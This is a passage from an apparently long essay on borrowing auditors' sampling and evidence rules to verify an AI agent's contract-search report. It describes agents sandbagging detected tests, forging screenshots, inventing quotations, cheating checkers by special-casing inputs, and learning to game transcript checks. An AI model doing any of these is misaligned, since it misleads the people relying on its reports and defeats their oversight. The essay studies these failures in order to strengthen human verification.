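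The agent should finish its work before the delegator draws the sample, and should not know which contracts are in it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. In the contract search, the likelier problem is that the agent comes across a file named "audit sample" and reads those contracts with special care. The sample would then look better than the rest of the work.

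The delegator also has to use each sample only once. If a sample turns up a missed clause, it makes sense to add that clause's wording to the instructions and run the search again. But the new search will do well on the old sample because the delegator used that sample to revise the instructions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a fresh sample for each new version and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as passing.

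The lawyer should test each sampled contract by reperformance, which means reading the signed contract and deciding whether it has the clause before seeing the agent's conclusion. A lawyer who only reads the agent's explanation and finds it sensible hasn't checked it against the contract. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a blind first pass, then a second in which the reviewers see the earlier classification, reconsider any disagreements and log every change of mind.

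People miss clauses too. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents. If the lawyer overlooks one missed clause in five, the sample needed at a 5% tolerable rate grows from 59 contracts to 74, because the lawyer finds only 80% of the errors in it.

The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. The expert audit in *VeRA* (2026), a method for generating mathematics questions with verified answers, shows how to adjust when they don't. Reviewers found no errors in 209 generated questions, which would put the error rate below 1.4% if the questions were independent. But many were variants that shared a program for computing the answer, so one faulty program could spoil several questions. Counting each family of variants once left 149 independent items and raised the limit to 2.0%. Contracts written from the same template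 can also share errors. If 30 of the 59 sampled contracts use one supplier's standard terms, the delegator learns much less from the sample than from 59 independent contracts.

### Dividing the contracts by risk

Auditors often divide a population into groups of similar items, called strata, and test the riskier groups more heavily. The agent's answers on the short form described earlier suggest how to divide the 963 contracts. It could not read 12 scans, read 310 contracts in full, and searched 678 for key terms. If 15 of its 37 finds came from the contracts it read in full and 22 from those it searched, the 963 consist of 12 unread scans, 656 searched contracts and 295 read in full.

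The delegator should first use the transcript to confirm how the contracts were divided into groups, since the agent supplied that division. A lawyer can then read all 12 scans. The searched contracts need more testing than the others because a search for key terms misses clauses with unexpected wording.

Companies that run agents already do something similar. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes teams that have a model score its confidence in each output. The teams send the low-confidence outputs to experts and also check a random share of the high-confidence ones. They need the random check because model judges can mistake a confident tone for success, as Advani found.

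Under ISA 530, a result applies only to the group from which the auditor drew the sample. An error-free sample from the 295 contracts the agent read is no evidence about the 656 it searched. The auditor projects the errors in each group separately and adds the projections.

For the same reason, a good result for this batch does not carry over to the next one. The formula covers only items that could have been selected, which excludes next month's contracts. Those may be longer, in another language or full of scans. Kaur makes the same point about tests for harmful output, whose results apply to real use only if the test inputs resemble real ones and the model has not merely learned to pass those particular items.

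A new model version is also a new source of errors. Even within one generation, GPT-5.6-luna misled far more often than GPT-5.6-sol in OverclaimBench. A delegator can pool samples from several batches if the model, instructions and type of document stay the same, but should start a new sample if any of them changes.

Sampling is also a poor defence against rare but serious failures. If an agent sends a confidential contract to an outsider once in 10,000 tasks, a delegator would need to check about 30,000 tasks without finding a failure to rule out that rate at 5% risk. It takes less work to check every outgoing email against the list of permitted recipients, or to block all other recipients.

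### Evaluating the errors

Auditors begin with the sampled items they could not test. If a cheque was properly cancelled, they replace it with another. If the paperwork for an item is lost, ISA 530 requires them to count the item as an error unless a suitable alternative test exists. Similarly, if the agent's task covered only current contracts, a sampled contract that ended years ago might be replaced. A contract that will not open counts as a missed clause unless the legal department has a readable copy. If such contracts were left out, the test would miss those that are hardest to read, where the agent is most likely to have failed.

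The auditor then projects the errors to the whole group. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds that they are overstated by a total of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected error is $60,000. If the tolerable error were $50,000, the account would fail. A projected error of $10,000 would leave a comfortable margin, but if it were close to $50,000, the true error could easily exceed the tolerable amount.

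A recent literature review, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), applied this to a model that had discarded records it judged irrelevant before people read the rest. Checking 207 of the discarded records turned up one that belonged in the review, a rate of 0.48%. At that rate, about nine of the 1,860 unchecked records would have been wrongly discarded, with a range from none to about 50. About half of the records that people read in full had qualified for the review, so nine lost records would mean about four lost studies. That would not change the main rankings, but it could turn one narrow majority, 42 studies out of 83, into a minority.

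Auditors must also find out why each error happened. If several errors share a feature, auditors may test every item that has it. If the agent missed a clause in a contract written in Dutch, for example, the delegator can list all the Dutch contracts and have someone read them.

An auditor can leave an error out of the projection only if it is an anomaly, which IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition, defines as an error that is demonstrably unrepresentative of the population. The FRC edition describes anomalies as extremely rare and requires the auditor to reach a high degree of certainty through further tests. The Dutch contract would qualify if the delegator had established that no other contract was in Dutch and that the language caused the miss. The agent's assurance that it was an isolated slip would not be enough.

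The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Under the PCAOB standard, discovering fraud ordinarily requires a broader look at its implications than discovering an honest mistake. If the sample shows that the agent overlooked a clause on page 30 of one contract, the delegator can count one error and project it to the full set of contracts. But if the agent's notes quote a sentence from contract 512 that the contract does not contain, the agent invented a record, and counting this as one error in 59 would understate the problem.

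One reason is that an invented record casts doubt on the evidence for everything else. The delegator may have relied on the agent's notes to learn how it interpreted the instructions and which contracts it searched, and can no longer trust those notes without another source. Another reason is that invented records are harder to catch. A plausible quotation looks like a real one until someone opens the contract, so the lawyer may have passed others in the sample. Both reasons hold whether or not the agent meant to deceive. After finding an invented record, the delegator should stop relying on anything that only the agent wrote, check all the quotations against the signed contracts, and consider starting again.

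### Resolving conflicting evidence

Sometimes two records disagree and nobody knows which is wrong. The XRB edition of ISA 500 and paragraph .29 of AS 1105 require the auditor to resolve such conflicts, and any doubts about a single record.

If the agent's list has 37 emails and the gateway's log has 36, accepting the log's figure because it ranks higher would leave the cause unknown. Two of the contracts may be with the same supplier, which received a single email. The gateway may have rejected a message because of a mistyped address. The missing email may have gone out through another service, or the agent may have recorded an email it never sent.

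Each explanation would leave evidence in another record. A duplicate supplier would appear in the contracts, a rejected message in the gateway's error log, and a second service among the tool calls in the transcript. If the transcript has no call for the 37th email, the agent's entry was false. The delegator can ask the agent for possible explanations, but has to confirm the answer in a record that the agent did not write.

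If the explanation is a duplicate supplier, the delegator doesn't need to do anything more. A mistyped address is a reason to check the other 36 addresses. If the agent used a second service, the log is not a complete record of what it sent. If the records don't show which explanation is right, the delegator should count that as a gap in the evidence when deciding whether to accept the work.

### Four possible decisions

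An auditor's opinion depends on whether there is a problem, what kind it is and how far it extends. ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, distinguishes accounts the auditor knows are wrong from accounts the auditor could not adequately check. It also distinguishes problems confined to particular items from "pervasive" ones, which affect so much of the accounts, or something so basic, that readers could not rely on the rest.

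| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | What a delegator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence is sufficient, and the accounts contain no material misstatement | Accept the work |
| Qualified | There is a material error or a material gap in the evidence, but it is not pervasive | Accept the work except for a named part |
| Adverse | The accounts are materially wrong, and the errors are pervasive | Reject the work |
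| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible errors are material and pervasive | Decline to decide, and get the evidence or have the work done again with better records |

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose the harness lost the transcript and the legal department's archive is closed. The search might be perfect, so the delegator has no grounds for calling it wrong, but also no basis for using it. Accepting the work because nobody found a fault would be a mistake. Before repeating the task, the delegator would arrange for the harness to store its transcript somewhere safe, because otherwise the second attempt could end the same way.

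An auditor gives one opinion on the accounts as a whole, but a delegator can judge each claim separately before deciding what to do with the report.

### The decision on the contract search

Suppose, as before, that 45 contracts contain the clause and the agent listed 33 of them, plus four that do not. The delegator does not know this. Because the company may soon be sold, the delegator decides in advance to tolerate no more than three missed clauses.

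| Part of the work | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 37 contracts on the list | A lawyer reads all of them | 33 have the clause; the other four mention a change of control but give the supplier no rights |
| The 37 emails | A script compares the whole gateway log with the signed contracts | All 37 went to the right addresses, and the agent sent no others |
| The 12 unread scans | The lawyer reads all of them | One has the clause |
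| The 656 searched contracts | The lawyer reads a random 60 | One has the clause |
| The 295 contracts read in full | The lawyer reads a random 59 | None has the clause |

The delegator accepts the agent's report of where the emails went because it was accurate, even though four suppliers received a notice they did not need. The list remains valid for 33 contracts.

The claim that the other 963 contracts lack the clause fails. One missed clause in the sample of 60 projects to about 11 among the 656 searched contracts, and at 5% risk there could be as many as 48. The scan adds one more. The estimated total is well above the tolerance of three, although the lawyer has found only two missed clauses. Up to 13 missed clauses could also remain among the 295 contracts the agent read in full, even though the sample of 59 had none.

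The delegator therefore gives the equivalent of a qualified opinion, accepting the report except for its claim to be complete. The errors are serious, but the delegator can separate them from the results the company can use. If the company had planned to give the list to a buyer as a full statement of which suppliers have these rights, the same evidence would justify rejecting the report, because the list would have to be complete to serve that purpose.

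The company sends notices to the two suppliers that the lawyer found. The missed clause in the searched group referred to "a transfer of the majority of voting rights", so the delegator adds that wording to the definition and has a model from another company check the 832 contracts that no lawyer has read. The lawyer will read whatever it flags, and the delegator will draw a fresh sample from the rest. Until then, the people preparing the sale can rely on a narrower statement than the agent's, that at least 35 contracts give the supplier rights if the company changes hands and the search for others is not finished.

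## Where the comparison with auditing fails

The contract search suits an auditor's methods unusually well. The signed contracts existed before the agent started, the company's mail gateway logs every email, and a lawyer can determine whether a contract contains the clause. Many tasks lack at least one of these features. Agents also differ from managers in ways that matter even for the contract search.

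### Records that cost nothing to write

Auditors rank documents above speech partly because documents are harder to invent. The swindlers at McKesson & Robbins had to produce orders, invoices and shipping notes for an entire fake trade. But an agent can write a 1,000-line log with a timestamp on every line about as easily as the sentence "I read all 1,000 contracts". The log's length, detail and consistency are therefore very weak evidence that it is genuine, though readers naturally trust them.

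AI agents sometimes forge evidence of their work. *WeaveBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and many of its tasks require screenshots as proof. Instructions before each run forbid drawing fake screenshots and list the permitted ways to take real ones. An agent that cannot take one may say so in a note and lose only the marks for that item. Agents still forged screenshots. An undetected forgery avoided the loss of marks, so they had an incentive to break the ban.

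An agent can easily forge its own records, so a delegator should probably drop the rule that prefers documents to speech for anything the agent wrote. The rules about source and control still hold, because forgery becomes difficult once a record is out of the agent's reach. In one experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), the researchers altered a coding agent's harness so that it reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the transcript. The false message appeared in 11 of 14 runs. The researchers then checked the results against a log of the program's calls to the operating system, which exposed all 11 false messages and flagged none of the 14 unaltered runs. Zhao and colleagues cite another result from the same study, in which a hash chain that the harness kept over its own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

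A checker can miss cheating even when it has a record the agent cannot edit. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a program that compares the files an agent can write with a signed record it cannot edit. The program looks for signs of cheating, such as a changed test file or a test log that the agent typed instead of running the test. It was tried on scripted agents, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how often real models cheat. The program missed a cheat that a model judge caught on all six passes, because it looked only for exact copies of test inputs and the cheating code instead treated inputs made up entirely of zeros as a special case.

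### Work that involves no outsider

Auditors can write to a company's banks and customers to check its records, but an agent that summarises reports or cleans up a spreadsheet deals with no outside parties. The most reliable kinds of evidence in the audit ranking therefore don't exist for much of what agents do.

Auditors have a similar difficulty with stock in a company's own warehouse, and they deal with it by counting the stock themselves. A delegator can usually make the same kind of check, because the files the agent worked from and the result it produced are still available. Comparing a few of the summaries with the original reports gives direct evidence without an outsider.

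For actions, a delegator can create the independent source of evidence that is otherwise missing. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to route consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control and that writes its own record. They also want standards to require a named second writer of records for every class of such actions. Auditors seem to accept well-controlled internal records as a partial substitute for outside ones. *To what extent does internal control effectiveness increase the value of internal evidence?* reports an experiment with 24 auditors from one large firm. Whether evidence was internal or external made less difference to their evaluations when controls were effective. The sample is small, and the experiment shows how auditors evaluate evidence, which may not be how they should.

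Some claims cannot be checked against another source. If an agent reports that it considered a doubtful clause and rejected it for good reasons, no one else can confirm that those were its reasons, so the delegator has to judge the clause again.

### Statements without penalties

Under section 1350 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each periodic report that contains financial statements. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the false certification is wilful, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years.

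The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) prohibits officers, directors and people acting under their direction from misleading an auditor if they knew or should have known that this could make the accounts materially misleading. The rule can apply to a customer who sends a false confirmation at a manager's request, and it applies even if the attempt to mislead fails. The SEC does not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes. A manager who signs a false representation letter and an outsider who sends the auditor a false reply could therefore both be punished.

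An agent has no savings or liberty to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses giving AI systems property, or bank accounts that deactivate when they run out of money, so that sanctions could deter them. It also notes that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some owners abandon a company's debts and start a new company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding the humans responsible is useful but insufficient, because they often lack information about an AI's true goals. It proposes that the law also identify agents with stable goals and give them their own incentives. Neither proposal helps a delegator who must decide now whether to accept an agent's report.

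Losing the penalties matters less than it seems to, because auditors never relied on them very much. The standards don't accept a representation as sufficient evidence by itself, even when lying can lead to prison, and the criminal law did not prevent forged documents at Parmalat and Wirecard. An agent's statement was already at the bottom of the ranking, so the lack of penalties does little to reduce its weight.

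Penalties have a greater effect on the evidence ranked above the lowest level, because they also discourage managers from falsifying ledgers and invoices. This is one reason most audited accounts are roughly right. Agents have no such restraint, and their reports often mislead. A delegator can therefore use an auditor's procedures but should not start with as much confidence in the agent as an auditor has in a client.

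### Error, fraud and intent

Auditors treat a lie very differently from a mistake. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, by the SEC's accounting staff, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional, and says auditors should not assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial. A manager who invented one $5,000 invoice had a reason to do it and may have invented others.

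Nobody has settled whether an agent intends anything in this sense, and its records won't settle it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes the general point that a log is evidence of recorded events, not of intent or omitted context. A delegator who finds a false claim therefore seems to have two bad options, because treating it as an isolated slip is too generous and treating it as fraud would mean throwing out a large share of all the work agents do.

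Auditors are not good at recognising intent in people. *Error or Fraud?* (Hamilton, 2020) reports experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers preferred leaving a transaction out of the accounts to recording it wrongly, and preferred leaving critical information out of a supporting document to including misleading information. The auditors were less skeptical of the omissions and generally believed they were unintentional. A rule that depends on intent therefore favours managers who commit fraud by omission. It would also favour agents, which often fail to mention a gap in their work rather than deny it.

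A better question for the delegator is whether the cause of one false claim would probably affect others. The evidence suggests that it often does, since most of the unfaithful reports that Yang and colleagues found contained more than one false claim. The delegator can also rerun the agent on the same task in new sessions. If in nine sessions out of ten it claims to have read the 12 unreadable scans, its other claims of completeness are suspect too. If it does so in only one, a slip is more likely. Either way, a false claim about coverage casts less doubt on a different kind of claim, such as a quoted clause that a lawyer can look up.

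### Evidence as a training target

Managers learn what auditors look at. In its inspection of the audit firm Grant Thornton, the PCAOB (2026) describes an audit in which the firm tested a control over shipments above a certain value but no control over smaller ones. A dishonest manager there would only have to keep each false sale below that value to avoid the tested control.

Training could teach agents the same lesson much faster. Suppose a developer runs an agent on thousands of document reviews and rewards the runs in which the transcript shows that the agent opened every file. Opening a file takes less effort than reading it carefully, so the agent may learn to open them all and skim. More runs then pass the check while the work gets no better, and every customer receives an agent that is good at passing it. In a small example of this, OpenAI's letter-writing model learned to add false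 word counts because a weak judge accepted them.

*Accountable partial understanding* describes a version of this problem that arises without any training. A coding agent writes a repair and then writes tests, which pass. The same workflow has produced both the repair and the evidence for it. The tests are evidence about the behaviour they exercise, but they may not show that the original weakness is gone.

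Delegators can limit this problem, though not remove it. They can sample an agent's work at random so that the agent cannot predict what will be checked. The PCAOB chooses some audits for inspection at random for the same reason. Delegators can also rely on evidence that an agent cannot produce without doing the work. A lawyer who reads 60 randomly chosen contracts is testing the result itself, and an agent can pass that test reliably only by being right about most contracts. A check of which files the agent opened is much easier to pass. If developers start to train agents against transcript checks, transcripts will gradually become weaker evidence of careful reading, and a delegator may have no way of knowing.

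### Work whose main question is quality

Suppose the agent's task is to recommend which suppliers the company should keep. The delegator could have a perfect transcript, a signed log and confirmations from every supplier, and still not know whether the recommendation is good. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a related point about audits of agents, warning that a high independence grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance".

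Auditors also deal with estimates that nobody can look up, such as the value of a newly acquired customer list. They test the data behind the estimate, the method and the main assumptions. A delegator can do the same with the agent's recommendation by checking the prices and delivery records it uses, and whether changing one assumption would change the conclusion.

Auditors also often fail to test estimates properly. In 2025 the PCAOB found insufficient testing of an estimate in four of the 27 Grant Thornton audits it reviewed. In one, the firm evaluated an important assumption in a cash-flow forecast only by questioning management. It compared another assumption with industry information but did not evaluate the significant difference it found.

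Checking that an agent's data is correct and its method is reasonable rules out some bad recommendations, but it doesn't show whether the agent missed a better one. To find that out, the delegator needs someone who knows the business, and the ranking of evidence is almost no help. An auditor's approach becomes less useful as tasks become more like writing a strategy and less like searching contracts.

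### Advantages that auditors lack

Other differences make a delegator's job easier than an auditor's. An auditor usually arrives after much of the year is over and cannot have the company repeat it, but a delegator can rerun the contract search on the same files and have a lawyer settle any differences between the two sets of results. However, two runs of the same model tend to share mistakes.

A delegator can also stop the work at a chosen point. If the harness had paused before the agent sent any email, the lawyer could have read the 37 contracts first, and four suppliers would not have received unnecessary notices. In software work, the delegator can undo a bad change by restoring a saved copy of the files, but neither pausing nor restoring files can recall an email already sent. Restarting from a saved point is safer if the agent's progress notes are reliable. Yang and colleagues recommend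 that these notes record established outcomes with their evidence and list pending checks separately.

Checking a whole population is often easy as well, as it was with the emails. This advantage over auditors is shrinking because auditors have begun to use agents to test controls over whole populations instead of samples, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note. The harness also records each tool call automatically, whereas nobody transcribes a finance director's telephone calls.

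Finally, a company pays its auditor and can use that to pressure it, but an agent doesn't pay the delegator and can't apply the same pressures. The SEC's list of improper influences includes threatening to cancel the audit because the auditor objects to the company's accounting, trying to have a partner removed from the audit, and offering future employment. The SEC's accounting staff also mention pressure over fees and deadlines.

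Delegators have their own reasons to approve bad work. They may have chosen the agent, may have promised the result to someone else, or may want to finish. Inspectors review a selection of audits each year, but usually nobody reviews a delegator's decision to accept a report.

### The cost of checking

Checking makes sense only if it costs less than the trouble it prevents. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes for each contract, reading all 1,000 would take 333 hours. The lawyer in the contract search read 168 of them (the 37 on the list, the 12 scans and the samples of 60 and 59), which took 56 hours. The expected cost of relying on the agent is:

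expected cost = C + p × m × L

Here C is the time spent checking, p is the chance that the search is incomplete, m is the share of incomplete searches that the check misses, and L is the loss, in hours of the lawyer's time, if the company acts on an incomplete list. The table uses 68% for p, from OverclaimBench, and an assumed 20% for m with the 56-hour check. With no check, m is 100%.

| Loss from acting on an incomplete list | Accept the report unchecked | Lawyer reads 168 contracts | Lawyer reads all 1,000 |
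|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 34 hours | 63 hours | 333 hours |
| 400 hours | 272 hours | 110 hours | 333 hours |
| 3,000 hours | 2,040 hours | 464 hours | 333 hours |

On these assumptions, the delegator should accept the report unchecked if the loss would be below about 100 hours, and have the lawyer check it if the loss would be between about 100 and 2,000 hours. Above that, reading everything is better than delegating with this check, so the delegator needs a stronger check or should not delegate the search.

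The boundaries are rough. The table leaves out the agent's fees and assumes that a lawyer who reads everything makes no mistakes, which overstates the lawyer's accuracy. It also leaves out the time needed to repair searches that fail the check. If each repair took 30 hours, the third column would rise by about 16 hours, because just over half of all searches would need one.

The size of the task also matters. A lawyer could read 50 contracts in 17 hours, so they would gain little from an agent whose work needed a serious check. Reading a sample of 59 takes about 20 hours whether the pile has 1,000 contracts or 100,000, so as the pile grows, testing the error rate takes a smaller share of the time needed to read everything. That share doesn't shrink for a test that rules out a handful of missed clauses, because the sample has to grow with the pile. For some tasks, such as summarising a long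 book without leaving out anything important, a full check is the same work as the task.

### How well auditors follow the ranking

The case for copying auditors would be weaker if the ranking didn't work for them. The best public evidence comes from the PCAOB, whose inspectors review selected audits and report those in which the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates of such audits for the six largest firms, which include the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

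| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025.

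Inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky, so these figures are not error rates for audits in general. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) warns that its selection is not representative and that results may not be comparable between years. At Deloitte and Grant Thornton, all 12 deficient audits in 2025 came from the risk-based selections, and none of the 17 audits chosen at random was deficient. By the formula for samples with no errors, the true rate could still be up to about 16%.

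The recent improvement is also in dispute. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, puts the odds that the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. He suspects that inspections became more lenient after the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but concedes that this is speculation because the inspection process is confidential. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

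*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the profession's own Center for Audit Quality, reports that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This probably undercounts wrong accounts, because inspectors cannot examine the company's books and often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong. Still, it suggests that auditors who rely on thin evidence rarely approve wrong accounts, because most accounts are sound before the audit begins. A delegator who was equally careless with an agent's report would let through far more errors.

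The kinds of faults matter more for delegators than the rates. At Grant Thornton, the most common fault in 2025, found in five of the 27 audits, was using data or reports without testing them enough. In one audit, the firm checked revenue against labour hours from the company's own time system without testing whether the hours were accurate and complete. In another, it relied on reports from computer systems whose controls the company had declared ineffective. The auditors presumably knew the rule that a company's records are only as good as its controls, but they did not apply it in these audits.

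*Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (Glover, Prawitt and Wilks, 2004) cites earlier research in which auditors generally took account of a source's competence and objectivity. In its own experiment, auditors compared a crude estimate of interest revenue with a company's figure, which was materially wrong. The estimate happened to match the figure for some auditors but not for others. Those who saw a match rated the estimate as stronger evidence, although its quality was the same. They lowered that rating after working through a more detailed estimate that exposed the error. When asked, 56 of 68 auditors said they would rather find no difference.

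In the second experiment, experienced auditors gave the crude method less weight when they had to describe its weaknesses before seeing its result. The same exercise had no effect on students, probably because they did not know enough about the method to see its flaws. Before opening a gateway log, a delegator could write down what it cannot show, but this will help only someone who knows how the log works.

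A reader's role also affects whether they consider the source of information. Reimers and Fennema (1999), in *The audit review process and sensitivity to information source objectivity*, had auditors either calculate an allowance for customers who would not pay or review someone else's calculation. Both groups then received new information from either the client or an independent credit agency. Only the reviewers took account of the source. If this carries over to AI agents, the employee who wrote the agent's instructions and followed its progress is a poor choice to judge its report alone, and a colleague who comes to it fresh is a better one.

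Judgements about a source can also fade. McCallen, Agoglia and Bennett (2020), in *Re-thinking Source Credibility*, found that auditors were more persuaded by weak evidence from a credible manager as time passed. They tended to rely on a general impression of the manager instead of asking whether the manager was competent on the subject at hand. The effect was smaller when the researchers had them document that specific competence. A delegator could do the same when an agent's report arrives, noting, for example, that the agent has been reliable at finding clauses in typed English contracts but has not been tested on scans.
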